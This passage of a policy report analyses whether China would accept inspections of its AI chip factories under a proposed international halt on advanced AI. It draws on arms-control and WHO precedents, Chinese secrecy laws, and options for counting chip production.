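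DW reports that in July 2021 the WHO proposed a second phase of its inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, which would include audits of laboratories in the area where the first cases appeared. Zeng Yixin, deputy head of China's National Health Commission, rejected the plan and accused it of arrogance toward science. He wanted the search to move to other countries after consultation among the WHO's members. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Zhao Lijian said investigators should not repeat work from the first phase, especially where it had reached a clear conclusion (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on July 22, 2021*). He also accused American politicians of using the inquiry to shift blame, and called for an investigation of Fort Detrick, a US Army research site.

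China's objection to repeat visits would be a serious problem in a chip factory. Inspectors would have to return to the same rooms many times, because a clean result one month would prove nothing about the next. The dispute over raw data could also recur, since Huawei might agree to go through production logs with inspectors but refuse to give them copies.

In June 2025 the WHO's director-general said that China still had not provided hundreds of early viral sequences or information about work and safety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. WHO (2025) did not rule out any hypothesis, including a laboratory leak. The WHO had no legal power to enter those laboratories, and China faced no automatic penalty for refusing.

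### What separates acceptance from refusal

China's choices do not follow a single rule. The table also includes a case from finance. In 2022 China let US regulators inspect the work of firms that audit Chinese companies, after Congress threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges.

| Case | Who would check | Treatment of China | What China would reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
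| Chemical plants | OPCW | Same treaty for all, with US exceptions | Mostly commercial information | Accepted |
| Civilian nuclear sites | IAEA | Similar to the other four nuclear powers | Sites that China chooses | Accepted |
| Test-ban stations | Multilateral body | Part of a worldwide network | Signs of explosions | Accepted |
| Company audits | US regulator | US rule for foreign companies | Financial records | Accepted under threat |
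| Plutonium reports | Nobody; voluntary reports | Same guidelines for nine countries | Material with military uses | Stopped |
| Warhead numbers | United States or a multilateral body | Equal rules for unequal arsenals | Military strength | Refused |
| Covid-19, second phase | WHO | Audits focused on Wuhan | Laboratory records | Refused |

China seems more willing to accept inspectors from a multilateral body, but that was not enough in Wuhan, and the audit case shows that China can accept American inspectors. Even inside the OPCW, China (2025) objects that members increasingly vote instead of deciding by consensus. Beijing may therefore care as much about keeping a veto as about the inspectors' nationality, and the draft halt agreement would give it a veto.

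China also cares about equal treatment, though its response to the US exceptions shows that it does not insist on perfect equality. The WHO plan looked worse to Beijing because it focused on one Chinese city after American politicians had accused China of causing the pandemic. A treaty that sent inspectors to SMIC but not to Intel would invite the same objection.

China's willingness to accept equal rules may depend on its relative strength in the field. It has the world's largest chemical industry and declared no stockpile of chemical weapons, so the CWC did not lock it into an inferior position, whereas nuclear limits might. Chips look more like warheads in this respect, since a cap on production could preserve the American lead in computing even if both countries followed the same rules.

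Sensitivity also explains the record fairly well. China has opened commercial plants to foreigners but withheld information about its military strength. Even the audit agreement may have had informal limits, though. Two weeks before it was signed, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave business reasons, but leaving would also keep American regulators from inspecting their future audits. Beijing might similarly offer inspectors access to a packaging company such as JCET while trying to exclude them from Huawei's own fabs.

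The inspections China accepted and those it refused differ at least as clearly in what China stood to lose by refusing. If China had refused the CWC, it would have lost trade, and if it had refused the audits, its companies would have lost access to American investors. Stopping the plutonium reports brought no comparable loss. But the threat of loss can't explain every case, because China built test-ban stations without a similar threat.

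Seven cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially since several often occur together. All three refusals involved sensitive information and had minor consequences for China, so they don't show what it would do if the consequences were serious. The cases also come from different periods. China signed its Additional Protocol and joined the CWC in the 1990s, when it was much weaker and wanted to join international institutions, but it ended the plutonium reports and refused the WHO audits under Xi. The negotiators of the older treaties also wrote rules that China could accept, so its membership doesn't show that it would accept more demanding ones.

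The record makes it plausible that China would accept scheduled visits to commercial packaging plants by an international body, if American plants received the same visits and refusing had real consequences. There is much less reason to expect China to accept permanent inspectors inside SMIC's advanced fabs, because it has never accepted anything comparable in an industry that it considered vital to its security and in which it was behind.

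## How Beijing treats scrutiny of its chip industry, and what a bargain would need

In its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, the Chinese government describes chip development in military terms. Under the heading "Victory in the Battle for Key Core Technologies", it promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs along the whole chain of chip production (English translation by Euclera). Its aims include better advanced manufacturing processes, high-performance processors, high-density memory and AI chips. These are close to what inspectors under a halt agreement would want to count.

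When party leaders proposed the 15th Five-Year Plan in October 2025, they made technological self-reliance a major goal for the first time in at least a decade, according to the South China Morning Post. The Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* describes the chosen technologies as both military and civilian priorities. The government also intends to study very large computing clusters and explore "pathways toward artificial general intelligence", in Liao's translation (*China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan*). A halt would therefore conflict with Beijing's stated goals for both AI models and chips.

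A more detailed plan for the electronics industry followed in September 2026. According to Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan*, it ranks chip breakthroughs first among the measures to strengthen the industry's foundations and sets a revenue target of 30 trillion yuan ($4.5 trillion) for 2030. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the target would lack a foundation without "controllable chips". In Xinhua's *China's five-year plan to elevate electronic information manufacturing sector* (2026), Liu Bin, an industry ministry official, described the goal as an "independent and controllable industrial base". In practice this means a supply that no foreign government can cut off. The draft halt agreement would give Washington a veto over SMIC's equipment purchases for AI chips, which is the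 kind of dependence the policy is meant to end.

The state has also invested heavily in the chip industry. Its main chip fund, known as the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The fund's investors include the finance ministry and the largest state banks, and it has supported SMIC, among other companies. A production cap would therefore reduce the value of the government's holdings, though state ownership would make it easier for Beijing to order a fab to admit inspectors.

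Xi Jinping has personally backed the push for chip self-sufficiency. On February 17, 2025, he met private business leaders in Beijing, and China Daily (2025) lists Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, among the six who spoke. Ren said that concerns about China lacking a "soul and core", meaning operating systems and chips, had subsided, according to VnExpress' *What did China’s leading tech executives discuss in meeting with President Xi* (2025). CSIS reports that Ren, whose company inspectors would most need to visit, also told Xi he was leading more than 2,000 companies toward over 70 percent self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028.

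### Laws that keep company records in China

A Chinese chipmaker could not lawfully give foreign inspectors all its records without government approval. Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law requires a company to get official approval before giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. Regulators can fine a company up to 5 million yuan for a serious breach and can close the business. An international inspectorate might not count as a law enforcement agency, but the same law restricts the export of "important data", a category that ministries define for their own industries. Fab logs of output, tool use and yields could easily fall into that category.

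Employees face greater risks than companies. China's state secrets law, which the legislature tightened in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology and in economic development. The 2023 version of the Anti-Espionage Law also covers documents and data related to national security and interests, even unclassified ones. Under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, a person who unlawfully gives state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organization normally faces five to ten years in prison, or up to life in the most serious cases. An SMIC engineer would want written assurance before answering an inspector's question about yield. Chinese prosecutors could treat the draft's offer of asylum to whistleblowers as encouraging espionage.

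These laws restrict companies and their staff far more than they restrict the government, which can approve whatever disclosures it wants. Article 36 requires officials to handle foreign requests according to China's treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Beijing has also rewritten secrecy rules to accommodate an inspection. Rules that took effect in March 2023, after the audit agreement with Washington, dropped the requirement that Chinese regulators lead any on-site inspection involving the audit papers of companies listed abroad.

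A chip treaty would need a similar Chinese law that listed the records inspectors could see and protected the people who provided them. If Beijing signed the treaty without passing one, SMIC could cite secrecy law every time an inspector asked for a file.

### What happened when outsiders looked

On October 9, 2025, China's Commerce Ministry put TechInsights, the Canadian teardown firm, on its unreliable entity list. Days earlier, Bloomberg had reported the firm's finding that Huawei's 910C contained foreign parts. The ministry barred TechInsights from trade and investment in China and told people there not to deal with it, in particular not to send it data. It listed 14 organizations that day, many of them in the defense business, and accused the group of military cooperation with Taiwan, hostile remarks about China, and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies.

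The ministry did not cite the Huawei teardown, so the timing only suggests a link. But of the three accusations, helping foreign governments fits TechInsights best. The firm can still buy Ascends outside China and study them without permission. If the teardown was the reason, Beijing objects to unwelcome findings about its chips even when nobody has entered a factory.

On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip in China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking functions in exported chips and unnamed American experts' claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It offered no technical evidence that the H20 had either feature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches.

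The lawmakers wanted location verification, which Senator Tom Cotton had proposed in the Chip Security Act that May. In one common design, a server in a known place sends the chip a message and the chip returns a signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Such a check does not let anyone switch the chip off, but the Chinese regulator raised tracking and remote shutdown together. A halt agreement might use similar checks to confirm that registered Ascend chips had not moved. Judging by the H20 dispute, Beijing would probably insist that Huawei build the checks itself, to a design that both governments had examined.

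Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that they had urged firms to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported a month later that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia model made for China, and in November Reuters reported a ban on foreign AI chips in new data centers with state funding. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described "a paucity of orders" for the more powerful H200 in November 2026, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He thought the Chinese were holding back to build their own chip industry. If so, the security complaint against the H20 may have been partly meant to protect Huawei's market. When a buyer chooses a Huawei Ascend over an Nvidia chip, there is also no foreign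 sales record of the purchase.

In September 2025 Huawei's Eric Xu published release dates for the Ascend 950, 960 and 970 series through 2028, along with their expected computing speeds and memory. Huawei has since announced how many super-nodes its customers have installed, but it does not publish its total output, its yields or the names of the fabs that make its dies. SMIC, which has public shareholders, stopped breaking down its revenue by process node in 2022.

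The two companies seem willing to publish what attracts customers and to withhold what would help Washington aim its export controls. Negotiators could therefore expect less resistance if inspectors asked for die dimensions, the number of memory stacks in a package and the serial number format, all of which a buyer can learn anyway. Yields and tool lists would be much harder to get.

### Why Beijing might refuse

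An inspection report could serve as a target list for sanctions. On December 2, 2024, the US Commerce Department added 140 companies to the Entity List, including SwaySure and Pensun, which SemiAnalysis had described weeks earlier as part of Huawei's apparent network of fabs. American officials had reportedly been considering these companies before SemiAnalysis published, so the analysis may not have caused the listing. Still, a Chinese official would notice that sanctions can come soon after a fab is mapped. Inspectors would learn far more than SemiAnalysis could from satellite images, including which foreign machine was the bottleneck on each line, and under the draft, Washington would receive everything they learned.

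The treaty could forbid governments from using inspection data for export controls. But if American officials read that a SMIC line depended on one type of Japanese pump, they would still know it, and they could claim to have learned it elsewhere. China would be better protected if the United States lifted its restrictions on every declared plant, because disclosing a plant's address would then be much less dangerous. Cryptographic methods could also let inspectors check some totals without seeing the records behind them.

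Chinese leaders would also worry that a freeze would lock them into a lower position. They faced a comparable choice in 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. Beijing denounced the treaty as a fraud that protected the three powers' monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the next year. It signed a complete test ban only in 1996, about two months after finishing a series of 45 tests. If Beijing thinks about chips the same way, it will accept a freeze only after it has built the industry it wants. By then, Chinese-made scanners and memory would have made that industry's output much harder for outsiders to count.

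China has already published arguments it could use to refuse a production cap. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the government claims an equal right for all countries to develop and use AI, and opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. It could present the cap as another such measure unless the United States gave up its export controls.

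Beijing may also expect relief from those controls without giving anything in return. In Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that China has already won some easing of the technology embargo while the United States has gained nothing strategically. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, thinks Xi's aim in the 2026 summits is "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". These are outsiders' readings of Chinese motives, and Washington tightened some chip rules the same month. But if they are right, Beijing has little reason to trade access to its fabs for concessions it might get by waiting.

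Leaving the agreement would be difficult too. Under the MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft, a withdrawing country would have 12 months to help disable its large clusters. If it then raced toward superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks and finally the destruction of its hardware. These terms apply equally to every member, but they would worry China more because the United States has more chips, more allies with advanced fabs and more experience of using sanctions.

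### Why it might agree

The United States and its partners have much more production to give up. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026 and Huawei 880,000, a ratio of about 26 to 1. (Neither figure covers a whole country's industry, since Google also designs AI chips and Huawei has Chinese competitors.) How much a cap would cost China depends on the rule that negotiators chose:

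- A freeze at 2026 rates would let Nvidia add about 22 million H100-equivalents more than Huawei each year.
- If both cut their output by half, that yearly difference would fall to about 11 million.
- If each could make 1 million, Huawei could increase its output by 14 percent while Nvidia would have to cut its own by 96 percent.

The United States would surely reject an identical ceiling of 1 million. But even a proportional cut would slow the growth of the gap, so a cap might not preserve the American lead any better than open competition. In Epoch AI's rough scenario for 2030, Huawei makes at most 18 million H100-equivalents, still fewer than Nvidia's expected output for 2026. Chinese officials who doubt that Huawei can catch up by then might see a cap as a good trade, while those who believe Ren's target would see it as giving up just before China closed the gap.

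China would also gain the right, for the first time, to inspect the fabs that supply Nvidia and the data centers of American AI companies, either with its own inspectors or through an international body with Chinese staff. Beijing now learns about American computing from company announcements and its own intelligence services. If it feared that an American lab was close to a decisive military advantage, inspection rights might be worth more to it than secrecy at SMIC.

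Relief from export controls is harder to value. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was chip bans, not money. Under the draft, China could normally expect approval to buy American chips for permitted uses. But the large training runs DeepSeek most needs them for would be illegal, and Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s even when Washington allowed the sales. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes giving members access to shared computing clusters. That could appeal to a country without an AI industry, but hardly to China, which would be one of the two founders and own many of the clusters.

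Memory might be a better inducement. It is a bottleneck for Huawei, and Chinese negotiators have already asked for it. A million stacks of the older type that Samsung sold to China would supply 125,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, or about 100,000 if 80 percent of packages worked. The United States could stop the supply if China broke the agreement, but it could not take back lithography machines already installed in SMIC's fabs. Sales of foreign memory would also give outsiders a record of part of Huawei's production again. But Beijing would probably accept the memory and keep making its own, so the record would become less useful each year.

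Some prominent Chinese scientists want limits on AI for safety reasons. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The statement did not mention factory inspections, and neither man speaks for the government. Xi has gone less far, telling Trump in November 2026 that their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

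Beijing's willingness to accept a bargain depends mostly on whether Chinese leaders come to see uncontrolled AI as a danger to their rule. If they regard a halt mainly as a trade negotiation, the terms of the caps and the offer of memory chips are unlikely to outweigh ten years of investment in self-reliance. If they fear what either country might build, they could accept some scrutiny of SMIC in return for a check on American labs.

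### Four ways to count

Negotiators could ask for much less than full access. The table compares four arrangements by what inspectors would see and what could still go wrong.

| Arrangement | Access in China | Main weakness | Claim to equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations alone | None | Nobody can check the totals | Strong: both sides file the same form |
| Counts at memory and packaging plants | CXMT, XMC and packaging firms | An undeclared packaging line | Fairly strong: commercial plants in several countries |
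| Full fab monitoring | SMIC, Huawei's fabs, memory and packaging | Small errors in yield and scrap | Depends on equal access to TSMC and other foreign fabs |
| Production stop | Enough of each fab to identify new AI dies | Chips made before the stop | Same ban for all, but unequal stocks |

Beijing would give up almost nothing by making declarations, but a false one would be hard to detect because outside estimates of Huawei's output in 2026 range from about 600,000 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If Huawei made 1.1 million and declared 700,000, the false number would still look reasonable. A declaration would at least give whistleblowers and intelligence agencies a specific claim to disprove, and later inspectors could hold China to it.

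Checks at memory and packaging plants would catch a lie that large if Huawei used the declared plants for all its chips. Inspectors would count finished packages without entering SMIC or seeing its process. But if SMIC diverted 1,000 wafers a month to a secret packaging line, that line could produce up to 275,000 Ascend 950PRs a year, equal to about 140,000 H100s. Memory checks would give little warning because these chips use phone-type memory.

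Full monitoring would close much of this gap by following wafers from the start. At the volume needed for the 950s in Epoch AI's forecast, each percentage point of error in the yield would hide about 19,000 H100-equivalents a year. Retesting scrap could reduce the error further. Full monitoring would be much better than declarations alone, but its error would still far exceed the draft's tolerance of about 80. It would also require SMIC to reveal its yields.

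Because a production stop would make every new AI die illegal, inspectors would not need to know how many of them worked. They could check the layout of each wafer and let SMIC keep its yield data secret. China would therefore have to disclose less commercial information under a stop than under full monitoring, though it would give up far more overall. Huawei would lose a business from which it expects $12 billion in 2026, and Beijing would have to abandon a central goal of its five-year plan. Negotiators would also have to agree on when a phone processor with AI circuits counts as an AI chip.

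The memory and packaging checks would be the easiest for Beijing to present as equal treatment. Under the same rules, inspectors would visit Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, the American memory maker Micron, and the companies that package chips for Nvidia. China would be opening commercial plants, as it has for chemical inspectors, and the rules would not single out Huawei by name.

Full fab monitoring would be awkward in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips. Equal access for Chinese inspectors would mean sending them to an island that Beijing claims as its territory. Taipei would have good reason to fear Chinese inspectors inside its most valuable industry, and Beijing would refuse to sign a treaty with Taiwan as a state. As a partial precedent, the IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants for decades under an arrangement that includes the United States, even though Beijing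 holds China's seat at the agency. International staff from neutral countries could probably inspect Taiwan's fabs in a similar way. Without such a solution, Beijing could complain that inspectors watched SMIC while the main source of American computing stayed closed to China.

A stop would apply the same rule to every country but leave their existing chip stocks unequal. In the data that Koopmanschap and Barten use, China has only about 5.5 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. Chinese officials could defend the stop by pointing out that the United States would give up far more new production. They could also criticize it as a new version of the 1963 test ban that preserves the lead of countries already ahead, and a nationalist audience at home would probably find that argument more convincing. Negotiators could soften this objection by requiring the side with more chips to retire some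 of them or place them under joint control.

### Where the talks stand

The United States and China have begun official talks about AI, but neither government has publicly proposed counting chip production. Their trade delegations discussed AI before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and the exchanges were "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On September 25 the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits.

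China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called them an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) otherwise differ only slightly, with Washington promising another exchange by November and Beijing promising one in November. Neither text mentions chips, factories or inspection.

Bessent added on November 10 that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This agenda covers what models can do and how governments warn each other when something goes wrong, which officials could discuss without knowing how many chips either country had.

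Six days later the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centers abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licenses to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

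Chips were among the most closely watched issues at that meeting, but Trump did not mention them in his opening remarks and China's official summary omits them. The leaders may have discussed them in private. In public, Trump has treated chips as something to sell or withhold. He told Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once Nvidia had more advanced ones. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the new curbs to test the fragile détente.

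The main AI result of the summit was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Bessent announced it on CNBC, but it appears in none of the written statements released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

The US government is also far from offering China a halt. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "globalist regulation" or anything else that would "control or stifle" AI, and Bessent wants American labs to keep their lead. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but the administration does not share her position.

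Experts could still use the dialogue to prepare for a bargain by agreeing on what counts as an AI chip, exchanging sample production declarations for old models, or trying out a sealed-record system at one packaging plant in each country. None of these steps would require Beijing to reveal SMIC's current output. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
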